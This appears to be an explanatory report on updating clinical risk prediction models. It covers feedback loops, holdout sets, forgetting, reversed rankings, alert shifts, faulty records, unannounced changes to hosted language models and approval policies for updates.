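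The loop in which treatment hides the risk can also be weak, in which case it mainly affects patients near the alert cutoff. If staff act on 30% of alerts and treatment then cuts the risk by a fifth, the average risk of the flagged patients falls by only 6%. A group with an untreated risk of 40% would have an observed risk of 37.6%. With a cutoff of 30%, the retrained model would still flag them, their treatment would continue, and later versions would also predict 37.6%. Their risk would have to fall by more than a quarter before they lost their alerts. But an untreated risk of 31% would fall to 29.1%, so patients at that level would lose their alerts after the first update.

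The first half of the loop seems to occur in real hospitals. Stanford's alerts appear to have prevented enough events that some patients would fall below the threshold if Epic or the hospital refitted the index to their outcomes. But the Stanford study did not test a refitted model, so it does not show that the second half occurred.

There is much less direct evidence for the whole loop. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) stated that researchers had noted such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. The later work by Liley, Vaid, Adam and their colleagues consists of mathematics and simulations. As an example from outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates appear to have amplified errors in house prices.

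The lack of clinical examples is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a locked model cannot learn from its own effects, and a hospital that retrains a model may not record which patients the model influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. The available figures for Kopanitsa's four live systems, for example, do not show how much of the decline came from successful treatment.

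The basic mechanism is well established, because it follows arithmetically whenever predictions change treatment and the treatment works. It is unknown how often it has damaged a real clinical model, or by how much.

### Recording who was affected

The easiest remedy is to record how the model is used. Vaid and colleagues conclude that this may be necessary for prediction models to remain viable, and Mount Sinai quotes Vaid as recommending that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. A useful log would include each score, the model version that produced it, whether staff saw it and what they did next.

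A hospital cannot tell from its log alone what would have happened without the model. Suppose a group of patients had a risk of 40% under the old model, and the hospital now observes 20%. The untreated risk could still be 40%, with treatment halving it, or it could have drifted down to 25%, with treatment cutting it by a fifth. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even when staff record their decisions, it is hard to say how much a score influenced them, because a doctor might have ordered the same treatment anyway.

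Training the next version only on patients who received a score but no treatment can make it underestimate risk, because doctors choose whom to treat. For example, 1,000 patients might have the same predicted risk of 40%, but the half who look ill have an untreated risk of 60% and the half who look well have a risk of 20%. If doctors treat 80% of those who look ill and 20% of those who look well, the untreated patients are 100 who look ill, with 60 events, and 400 who look well, with 80 events. Their average risk is 28%, so a model trained on them would put all 1,000 patients below the 30% cutoff.

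Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction. This would show how much the prediction changed their minds. It would also interrupt their work, so Adam and colleagues propose doing it only for a random sample of patients.

### Holdout sets

With a holdout set, the hospital does not have to reconstruct what would have happened without the score. It randomly selects some patients for whom it does not calculate a score, treats them according to ordinary good practice, and trains the next version of the model on their outcomes. It needs to do this only for a period shortly before each update.

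Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The ASPRE score estimates the risk from early measurements, including ultrasound, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia, so a score refitted to women who took it would underestimate the risk. Refitting it to women in a holdout set would give a better estimate, but more of these women would develop pre-eclampsia because their aspirin would be less well targeted.

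The right size for the set is a compromise. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where N is the total number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost of having no score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of using a score trained on n patients. More holdout patients make the next score more accurate, but fewer patients benefit from it.

Suppose that going without a score does each patient 1 unit of harm, and that using a score trained on n patients does 500/n units. A score trained on 500 patients is then no better than none. For a population of N patients, total harm is lowest when the holdout set has √(500N) patients. That is 50,000 of 5 million patients (1%), 5,000 of 50,000 (10%), or about 1,600 of 5,000 (32%). A small hospital would have to hold out nearly a third of its patients, so it would probably do better to share a holdout set with others.

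Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with enough patients, using a holdout set has a lower total cost than keeping an old model or retraining it on outcomes it has influenced. The proof assumes continual drift and a score whose benefit depends directly on its accuracy. The result does not mean that every hospital should have a holdout set. In the example with 50,000 patients, the total cost of using one is about 9,500 units, or 0.19 per patient, while keeping an old locked model that had lost only a tenth of its possible benefit would have a total cost of 5,000 units.

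The ethical objection to a holdout set is that some patients go without a tool that the hospital believes is helpful. At Stanford, withholding alerts from 100 patients near the threshold might lead to about 10 more events. The argument in favor is that the alternatives also harm people, but less visibly. A holdout set limits the harm to a known group, whereas a badly updated model can give worse predictions to everyone. That argument is strongest when the outcome is not life-threatening and ordinary care is good. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as examples. They accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital will have to use a less accurate score.

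Staff can also undermine a holdout set by learning what the score responds to and applying the same reasoning to patients without a score. Assigning separate teams to the two groups would reduce this problem. Using the holdout set only for checks that need less data would also help. A few hundred patients may be too few to refit a model, but they could show whether its intercept is roughly right.

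Even a modest share of records that the model has not influenced can limit a feedback loop. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models that train partly on their own labels. If people provide m new labels in each round and the model provides k, the total growth in bias is at most (m + k)/m times the error that one round of training can add. When people provide 10% of the new labels, the limit is ten times that error. The formula does not transfer directly to patients, because the experiments used images and text, and because a prediction influences a patient's outcome but does not determine it.

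### Randomized deployment and risk under a stated treatment

A cluster-randomized trial assigns whole wards, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model. Its main purpose is to measure whether using the model improves patients' outcomes, which cannot be determined from the model's accuracy. The groups without the model also provide records that the model did not influence, which can serve as a holdout set for the next version. Simply comparing outcomes before and after release is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

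Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may need recalibration and another test. A hospital could not run one for every monthly update, but it could randomize the first release and keep a small comparison group afterwards, as long as the risk to those patients is acceptable.

The remaining approach is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary model estimates a patient's risk under whatever treatment similar patients received, whereas prediction under intervention estimates the risk under a specified treatment. For the patients in the first example, such a model would give a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Both figures would remain correct if the hospital began treating everyone, so greater use of the treatment would not look like a fall in the untreated risk.

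It also gives doctors more relevant information. Doctors who use an ordinary risk score to allocate treatment are assuming that patients at higher risk benefit more, or that patients with a very poor outlook do not benefit at all. In the ECMO example, a low chance of survival might mean that treatment is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure but worthwhile for a transplant patient.

Both figures are hard to estimate. Data from randomized trials of the treatment are best, but ordinary records can work if they include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. One method weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of being treated or untreated, whichever occurred. In the earlier group of 1,000, patients who looked ill had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each of the 100 untreated patients who looked ill counts as five. Patients who looked well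 had an 80% chance, so each of the 400 untreated patients who looked well counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 400 events among 1,000 patients, which gives the true untreated risk of 40%.

Weighting works only if the record shows who looked ill. If doctors relied on signs that nobody wrote down, the model would still estimate the untreated risk at 28%. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If staff always treat patients above the cutoff, weighting cannot recover those patients' current untreated risk, and the hospital would need a holdout set, a trial or outside data to estimate it.

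## What else can go wrong when a model is updated?

An update can do harm even if the model has never influenced anyone's treatment. The new version can lose something the old one had learned, flag different patients, or learn an error from the records. Sometimes the supplier makes the change, and the hospital may not know about it.

### Forgetting

How much a model can forget depends on how the hospital retrains it. The Perth models started from scratch each time and learned from every record so far. Fine-tuning starts from the current parameters and adjusts them to fit only the new records. It takes less computation and needs no old data, but it can change parameters that matter only for patients absent from the new records.

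Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its model on summer patients, none of whom has influenza. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for a positive influenza test would normally stay the same, because that input is zero for every patient. In a neural network, the same weights serve many kinds of patients, so adjusting them for summer patients can also change the predictions for influenza. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when an update causes a model to lose much of what it had learned.

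Armstrong and Clifton (2021), in *Continual learning of longitudinal health records*, trained networks on one American intensive care unit after another to predict death in hospital. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 50%. After 35 hospitals, one type of network averaged 52.0% across all of them when fine-tuned on each in turn, and 56.9% when trained on all their records together. Neither model is useful, but the fine-tuned one's advantage over chance was less than a third of the other's.

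The influenza example is plausible but unproven. The same study found no serious forgetting between seasons, and three of the four types of network did slightly better when fine-tuned season by season than when trained on all the records together. Armstrong and Clifton suspect that the dates in their database are disguised too thoroughly for a fair test, and they describe the paper as work in progress.

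One remedy is replay, which mixes some old cases into each round of training. Another penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old patients:

loss = error on new patients + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, Fᵢ measures how much the old predictions depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ reduces forgetting but also limits learning.

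In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies. They trained networks on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, then on patients from another part of the country. The table shows some of the results, with AUROC averaged across both groups.

| Prediction and new region | Fine-tuning | Penalty | Replay |
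|---|---|---|---|
| 25 acute conditions, South | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.728 |
| Death in hospital, South | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Death within 24 hours, Northeast | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.839 |

Replay with only 500 stored patients helped a great deal with the 25 conditions but made the last prediction worse. The data here changed greatly between regions rather than over time. Staff in the Northeast recorded coma scores almost five times as often as staff in the Midwest.

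Armstrong and Clifton found that replay was the most stable remedy over long sequences of hospitals, while penalties did no better than plain fine-tuning after about five hospitals. No remedy matched training on all the data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget even when it replays all its old data.

Replay requires the hospital to keep patients' records, which may need ethical approval or a data-sharing agreement. Replay also preserves old patterns the model should lose. *Continually-Adaptive Representation Learning Framework for Time-Sensitive Healthcare Applications* (Choudhuri, Jang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hydroxychloroquine. Before COVID-19, the drug's name in a clinical note strongly suggested malaria, but afterwards it may not have.

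Forgetting, in which an update makes a model worse on cases it used to handle well, has appeared in experiments, but nobody seems to have documented it in a live clinical model. A locked model avoids forgetting but grows out of date for other patients. A hospital that is allowed to keep its records can retrain an ordinary risk model on the full history in minutes, so it has little reason to accept much forgetting. It should still test each update on last winter's patients and on patients with rare conditions, because worse performance in either group would barely change the average over recent patients.

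### Reversed rankings

An updated model can be more accurate overall and still be wrong about patients whom the old version ranked correctly. Clinicians who have learned when to trust the old version may then trust the new one in the wrong cases.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure of this. It uses the same pairs as the AUROC, each made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not:

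compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly.

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, so the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. The new version still ranks 25 of those 26 correctly, for a compatibility of 0.96. It also corrects three of the old version's four mistakes.

The two AUROCs limit how bad the compatibility can be. Its lowest possible value is

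(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC.

An update that raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 could still have a compatibility as low as 0.775, meaning that it reversed more than a fifth of the patient pairs the old version ranked correctly. Recalibration with a positive slope always has a compatibility of 1 because it doesn't change the order of patients.

Ötles and colleagues tested whether developers could make updates more compatible by training for compatibility directly. They used data from 8,577 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III to build models that predict death in hospital. They trained the old models on 1,000 patients and the updates on 5,000 others. Standard updates had an average compatibility of 0.947. Adding a penalty for reversed pairs raised it to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The AUROC fell by 0.009, which was within the range of chance.

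That gain came with a loss that the two figures don't fully show. If the old model's AUROC was about 0.80, the penalty preserved about 15 more correct rankings per 1,000 pairs. Since the AUROC still fell by 0.009, the update must have corrected about 24 fewer of the old model's mistakes per 1,000 pairs. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much clinicians rely on the old rankings, and the study involved no clinicians. Ötles and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people work less well with a model that starts to fail where it used to be right. The study also split one set of patients at random, so there was no drift for the updates to correct.

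Reversals are therefore easy to find in old records, but the claim that they harm clinical decisions is still unproven. Calculating compatibility before release is easy, since it needs only the two versions' predictions and known outcomes. A hospital could then tell staff which kinds of patients have moved up or down in the ranking. Refusing every update that reverses a ranking would be a mistake. In the 11-patient example, doing so would keep four errors to avoid one new one.

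### A different number of alerts

Recalibration can change who gets an alert even though it preserves the ranking of patients by risk. Suppose a hospital alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk reaches 15%. Its model has begun to overestimate risk, so the hospital halves every patient's predicted odds. Patients who were just above 15% then fall below the threshold and no longer trigger an alert.

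| Patients | Old predicted risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 250 | 20% | 11.1% |
| 150 | 40% | 25.0% |

Alerts fall from 400 to 150. If the new risks are right, about 81 of the 1,000 patients will have the event. The old alerts covered about 65 of them, and the new alerts cover about 38. Precision therefore rises from 16% to 25%, while sensitivity falls from 81% to 46%. The AUROC does not change.

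Whether this is a problem depends on why the hospital chose 15%. If treatment is worthwhile only above that risk, the 250 patients in the middle group should never have had alerts, and the update corrected a mistake. If the hospital chose 15% to catch four in five events, it needs a lower threshold, such as 10%.

A similar effect appears in the records of American veterans. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013, then ran them on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever an adaptive window detected worsening calibration, which happened six times for the readmission model.

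Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. The locked model's sensitivity rose over those years. Recalibration restored accuracy and calibration but lowered sensitivity below its starting point of 69%. Someone who checked only accuracy would not have known that the recalibrated model was missing a larger share of readmissions.

This was a replay of old records, so no patient missed an alert because of it. Alerts can also shift when a model is left alone, as happened with the sepsis model at the German community hospital. The safeguard is to run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and compare the number of alerts before switching. This takes little computing, but it is harder for clinicians to agree on what the threshold is for, which they may never have written down.

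### Gains that miss some patients

A single correction for all patients mostly fits the largest group. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every patient in a group that is 91% men, as in the veterans' data. The men's true risk has fallen to 6%, while the women's is still 10%. Recalibration lowers everyone's estimate to about 6.4%. The error for men shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4, but the error for women grows from zero to 3.6. The average error falls from 3.6 points to 0.7, so the update looks like a success.

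In the locked models, the accuracy gap between women and men grew over time for all three outcomes. Recalibration brought the gap back almost to its original size for readmission, reduced it somewhat for death and had no clear effect for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

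The locked pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between men and women over time, but only because it worsened for men and stayed about the same for women. Recalibration helped men more than women, so the gap in later years was wider than it would have been without it. It would be odd to call that harmful, since without recalibration the men would have had worse predictions. These findings are clearer evidence that groups benefit unevenly from updates than that an update makes predictions less accurate for any group. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they tested many measures without fully correcting for chance.

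*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a similar problem with a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining improved its overall performance but did not remove the disparities for patients who had already taken opioids. The model was miscalibrated and systematically underestimated risk. The range of thresholds at which the model was useful also shifted, so a hospital might need a different threshold for some groups.

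Testing each update separately in the groups that matter is a safeguard, but it requires many patients. The veterans' data include about 3,700 operations on women per quarter across the whole country. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is at most about 37 deaths, and a single hospital might have none. Recalibrating the model separately for each group also requires many patients. Pooling data from several years or hospitals helps, though the older records may no longer apply.

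An old model can also become less fair as its patients change, so refusing an update does not by itself protect them. A reasonable test is to compare the old and new versions on current patients from each group. If the new version does worse for one group, the hospital could keep the old version for that group until it has enough data to build a better one, although it would then have to maintain two versions.

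### Faulty records

If a data feed breaks, a locked model makes bad predictions until someone repairs the feed, but a model that learns from the faulty data can keep making them after the repair.

The missing troponin code at the Mayo Clinic suggests how this could happen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a troponin test and a 20% risk of some event, while the other 800 have no test and a 2.5% risk. The laboratory adopts a new code, and half the results stop reaching the model. The record appears to contain 900 untested patients, 40 of whom have the event, so a retrained model learns that untested patients have a 4.4% risk. After someone reconnects the code, the error remains in the model's parameters, and the model still assigns a 4.4% risk to the 800 patients who really had no test, almost twice their true risk.

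Alarm-triggered retraining makes a model more likely to learn from faulty data. A broken data feed looks like sudden drift, so it can set off the alarm. A system with an adaptive window then retrains the model on records from after the break. Short windows also give each bad record more weight. Two hundred bad records make up 10% of a 2,000-patient window but only 0.2% of a 100,000-patient history.

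Someone able to alter records or outcome labels could also deliberately tamper with the next version of a model without access to the model itself, and the result might look like ordinary drift. Systems that learn continuously are more exposed, because nobody reviews the data between updates.

Broken data feeds occur in live care, and simulations have shown that false labels can damage later versions of a model. No published study seems to have measured a case in which a broken feed or tampering reached a working clinical model through an update. The lack of published cases is weak reassurance, because a hospital would need careful records to notice one.

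*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain, and having a plan for returning to the previous version. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds that each release should come with a record of the data and software used to build it, and that the model's performance should be rechecked when an input mapping changes. A hospital that keeps this record for each version can find out which ones were trained on the bad data. Access controls and a small set of independently checked cases would help protect against both tampering and accidents.

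These precautions take staff time and delay the update. When drift is slow, the old model usually loses little accuracy over a few weeks, so the delay is worthwhile. In a pandemic there is less time, and an intercept shift may be a better stopgap than a full refit because its effect is easier to check. Going back to an old version works only if the hospital can still supply the inputs it needs.

### Changes made by a supplier

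Hospitals that buy a model may have little control over when it changes. Ötles and colleagues note that Epic's sepsis model, which tens of thousands of American clinicians use, was updated after reports that it performed poorly.

Hosted language models can change even less visibly. Hospitals and researchers use them to turn clinical notes into structured data, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, which a risk model can then use as input. The supplier runs the language model on its own computers and may replace it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has become worse. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* warns that local teams cannot reliably detect an unannounced version change.

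A newer version of a language model can extract clinical data less completely than its predecessor. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the latest notes of 100 patients at Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease and asked the same ten yes-or-no questions about each patient. Three specialists agreed on the correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 91.3% of the true "yes" answers, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found only 79.6%, while precision barely changed.

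The published figures imply that about a third of the correct answers were "yes". The newer version therefore missed about 68 of them instead of 29, and the share of "yes" answers in the extracted data fell from about 32% to 28%. A risk model that used this data would receive inputs that made the patients appear healthier than before.

Chen and colleagues had refined their prompts on GPT-4o and turned off the newer Claude's extended reasoning, so a hospital that adapted its prompts might have seen a smaller drop in performance. But a hospital can't adapt its prompts if the model is replaced without notice. Stanford's gateway hid the exact version of the OpenAI models, so even the researchers could not record it.

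Not every new version causes trouble. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, checked 380 notes for 29 conditions. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, had F1 scores of 72.2% and 71.8%. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number.)

A stable F1 score can hide a large change in a model's output. Between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, F1 rose only from 70.8% to 71.2%. But recall rose from 67.4% to 78.5% and precision fell from 74.6% to 65.1%, so the newer version recorded about a third more diagnoses in the same notes. In a risk model that counted diagnoses, this would have looked like a sudden rise in illness.

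Average scores can also hide changes between model versions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times to separate real changes from chance. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, yet results were reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on that test fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored superficial formatting. Formatting matters if hospital software requires a bare "yes" and the model returns a sentence. The questions were not clinical, so the percentages may not carry over to patients' notes.

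It is also hard to predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single signal, including the model's own confidence, worked across all tasks. A hospital therefore can't simply have a person check the answers the model is unsure about and trust the rest.

Medical advice from public chatbots has improved in some cases and worsened in others. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* gave chatbots the same 12 cases 11 months apart. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes moving closer to the guidelines and sometimes further away. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between replies. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, GPT-4o's average score on four cancer cases rose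 from 0.50 in August 2024 to 0.88 in August 2025, under the same product name. A hospital that tested GPT-4o in 2024 and still used it a year later would have had a better model, but one it had not tested.

The simplest safeguard is to request a specific dated version of the model. That works until the supplier retires it, a problem that *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines in published research. A hospital can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. In the Stanford test, one such model, gpt-oss-120b, was 97.5% accurate, compared with an average of 96.2% for the three specialists. It ran on two high-end graphics processors, which the hospital has to buy or rent and maintain. Even a fixed version could still go out of date as the notes change.

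Hospitals that use a hosted model can keep a fixed panel of their own notes with agreed answers and test the model on it regularly, much as laboratories run control samples. A panel like Stanford's requires 1,000 answers per run, which would cost at most about $110 at the prices in the study. The specialists' time is the larger expense, and they would have to add new notes occasionally as documentation changes.

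Replacing the language model can also require updating the risk model that depends on it. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that switching between two sizes of a supplier's model changed the main admission category for close to half of discharge summaries. If the old training data came from one version and new patients' data come from another, the hospital may have to extract the data from all its old notes again. Ten questions about each of 100,000 notes would require a million answers, costing anywhere from under $1,000 to about $110,000.

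## How are updates tested, approved and monitored?

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict deterioration in 1,000 patients a month. In September, its monitoring system raises an alarm because the model predicts that 20% of patients will deteriorate, but only 12% do. The hospital has to decide whether to update the model, how to test the new version and how to withdraw it if something goes wrong.

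### From alarm to release

When monitoring raises an alarm, staff first check the records for missing inputs, new laboratory codes, and changes in how the software counts visits or how the outcome is defined. If a broken data feed caused the alarm, they repair the feed and do not update the model. They also consider whether the model's alerts prevented some of the events it predicted. If so, a holdout set of patients for whom alerts are withheld would give a better estimate of the risk without alerts.

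If the drift is real, developers set aside test records before they build a new version, and they write down what that version must achieve. Each patient's admissions should all go into either the training data or the test data, because a flexible model may do unusually well on patients it was trained on. A test set becomes less useful each time developers use it. If they try 20 versions on the same 2,000 patients and keep the best, part of its lead is luck, so the final check needs records from patients who weren't in the training data or any earlier test.

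The developers then run the old and new versions on the same patients, including recent ones and some from earlier periods, such as last winter. They compare the two versions' ranking, calibration and number of alerts. They also measure compatibility, which is the share of the old version's correct rankings that the new one keeps.

Subgroups need the same comparison, but a group that makes up 5% of 2,000 test patients has only 100 members, about 12 of whom deteriorate. An AUROC of 0.80 from so few patients has a standard error of about 0.08. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces the uncertainty, but the hospital still could not rule out a drop of 0.01 in AUROC. It may have to release the update and keep checking its performance in this group.

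The next step is a silent trial, in which the new version scores live patients but staff see only the old version's scores. This can reveal inputs that arrive too late or many more alerts than before. It is less reliable for comparing accuracy, because staff act on the old version's alerts. For example, each version might flag 100 patients, with 50 flagged by both. Every flagged patient has a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Staff treat the 50 patients flagged only by the old version, and 10 deteriorate. They do not treat the 50 flagged only by the new version, and 20 deteriorate. The new version therefore appears twice as good at finding sick patients, even though the two are equally good.

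The hospital then releases the new version on one unit. In a month, it can learn whether alerts reach the right people and whether staff have time to respond to them, but not whether the update is slightly harmful. A unit with 250 patients a month has about 30 deteriorations, and chance can easily move that number by five in either direction.

Before the wider release, the hospital decides what would make it return to the old version, such as a doubling of alerts. It keeps the old version installed, with its alert threshold and input mappings, so it can switch back in minutes.

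Manufacturers follow some of the same steps. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a commercial system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. In subgroups, its performance could fall below the previous version's by no more than a set margin.

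### Small losses that add up

An update can pass every test and still be slightly worse than the version it replaces. No test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so the hospital has to allow a small loss, called a non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 0.01 AUROC and each version is compared only with the one before it, ten updates can lower a model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 while each stays within the margin.

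That is the worst case, because a proper non-inferiority test requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin, so a version that is truly 0.01 worse would pass only about 5% of the time. But a version that is 0.005 worse would usually pass if the test included enough patients, and ten such updates would lower the model's performance to 0.80. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a developer submits 20 versions that are each 0.01 worse and tests each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

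Statisticians call the gradual loss of performance over successive updates "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for clinical software. The proposed versions alternated between losing 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity while gaining 1.25 points of specificity, and the reverse. After two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. The margin for an acceptable loss was 5 points, so each update looked acceptable.

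When the policy compared each version only with the current one, it approved about nine updates. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing each version with the original prevented most of this decline but allowed later updates to undo earlier gains. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy that compared them only with the weak original approved about 42 updates and finished with a sensitivity of 74.9%. Stricter policies finished at 79.9% because they preserved the earlier gains.

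The stricter policies require each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and they limit the total number of bad approvals. In the simulations, the error budget was 0.2, which for one policy meant at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses up some of the budget, so a developer who submits many versions faces stricter tests. One policy restores some of the budget when a version proves clearly better than its predecessors. In the first simulation, these policies kept sensitivity at about 78%.

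The drawback of strict approval policies is that they slow improvement. In a simulation where the developer retrained on a growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the period under the strict policies and 92.2% when every update was deployed immediately. Both approaches ended at about 95%. The simulated model started with only 20 training patients, so early updates were unusually valuable, and a mature hospital model would probably lose less by waiting.

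The strict policies can fail under drift because they rely on the better of two versions staying better. When Feng and colleagues repeatedly reversed the ranking of the versions, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. They recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using such a policy. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

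Comparing versions with each other can hide drift that affects them all. If the current version's AUROC has already fallen from 0.85 to 0.80, a new version at 0.80 passes. A hospital therefore also needs a fixed minimum. Fibresolve's overall targets are one example, because they stay the same across updates. Its subgroup checks compare each version with the previous one, so small losses within a subgroup could still add up.

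Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a policy that adjusts to drift. It draws on a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have worked best so far. It can also abstain from giving a prediction, for a penalty that the hospital sets in advance. If the worst possible prediction has a penalty of 1, abstaining has a penalty of 0.20 and the allowed margin is 0.02, the average penalty stays at or below 0.22, however bad the developer's proposed updates are. In simulations, the policy abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates quickly when the data were stable.

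The guarantee depends on the data changing by no more than a known amount between periods, and on the hospital learning the true outcomes of a random sample of patients. It also depends on how much harm the hospital assumes will result when the model abstains. On a busy night, a missing deterioration score might do far more harm than assumed.

### Recalibration with a performance guarantee

A hospital that updates a model after every patient cannot run a separate trial of each version. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that instead limits how much worse continual updating can be, on average, than leaving the model locked. Two of the researchers work for the FDA.

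Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model predicts a 20% risk, the loss is 1.61 if the patient deteriorates and 0.22 if not. "Type I regret" is the increase in average loss compared with locking the model, or zero if there is no increase. "Type II regret" is the increase compared with the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight. Updating too readily tends to raise Type I regret, and updating too slowly raises Type II regret.

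Their simpler method starts by assuming the original model is about right, then adjusts the recalibration formula a little after each outcome. In the September example, lowering the predicted risk from 20% to 12% requires an intercept of about −0.61. If the hospital gives its starting assumption about the intercept as much weight as one month of data, the method moves the intercept about halfway after a month, to −0.31, and predicts 15.6%. After three months, it predicts about 13.7%. A stronger starting assumption would protect better against chance variation but take longer to correct the risk.

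For d adjustable numbers and T patients, the limit on Type I regret is proportional to

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d).

For an intercept and a slope, this is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. For 12 adjustable coefficients, it is 0.09 after 500 patients. The full limit includes other constants, so these figures show only how it scales. The guarantee is useful for recalibration but may be of little use for a model with hundreds of adjustable coefficients.

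A second method allows for the right correction to change again. It can follow drift more quickly, but its guarantee is weaker because part of the limit it sets does not shrink as more patients are seen.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 108,002 admissions to UCSF Health in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which 2,756 of the admissions had. The calibration index in the table is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

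| Model | Average AUROC | Average calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Recalibrated, simpler method | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Recalibrated, second method | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Continually refitted | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Original and refitted combined, simpler method | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Original and refitted combined, second method | 0.925 | 0.482 |

Recalibration corrected much of the error in the predicted risks. Refitting also improved the ranking, but this may be due more to the extra data than to correcting for drift, because the original model was trained on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with COPD. The diagnosis codes also span the 2015 switch to ICD-10, so some of the drift may reflect changes in coding.

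The guarantee covers average performance over the whole period. The updated model can still be worse than the locked one at a particular moment, as it sometimes was in the simulations, especially early on or after a bad refit. The guarantee applies to each subgroup only if the hospital runs a separate copy of the method for each. In the basic setup, each patient's outcome is known before the next patient arrives, which is unrealistic for outcomes such as death within 90 days. The researchers also assume that outcomes are accurate and that the model can be evaluated without bias, which may not hold if its predictions change treatment.

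### What American rules require

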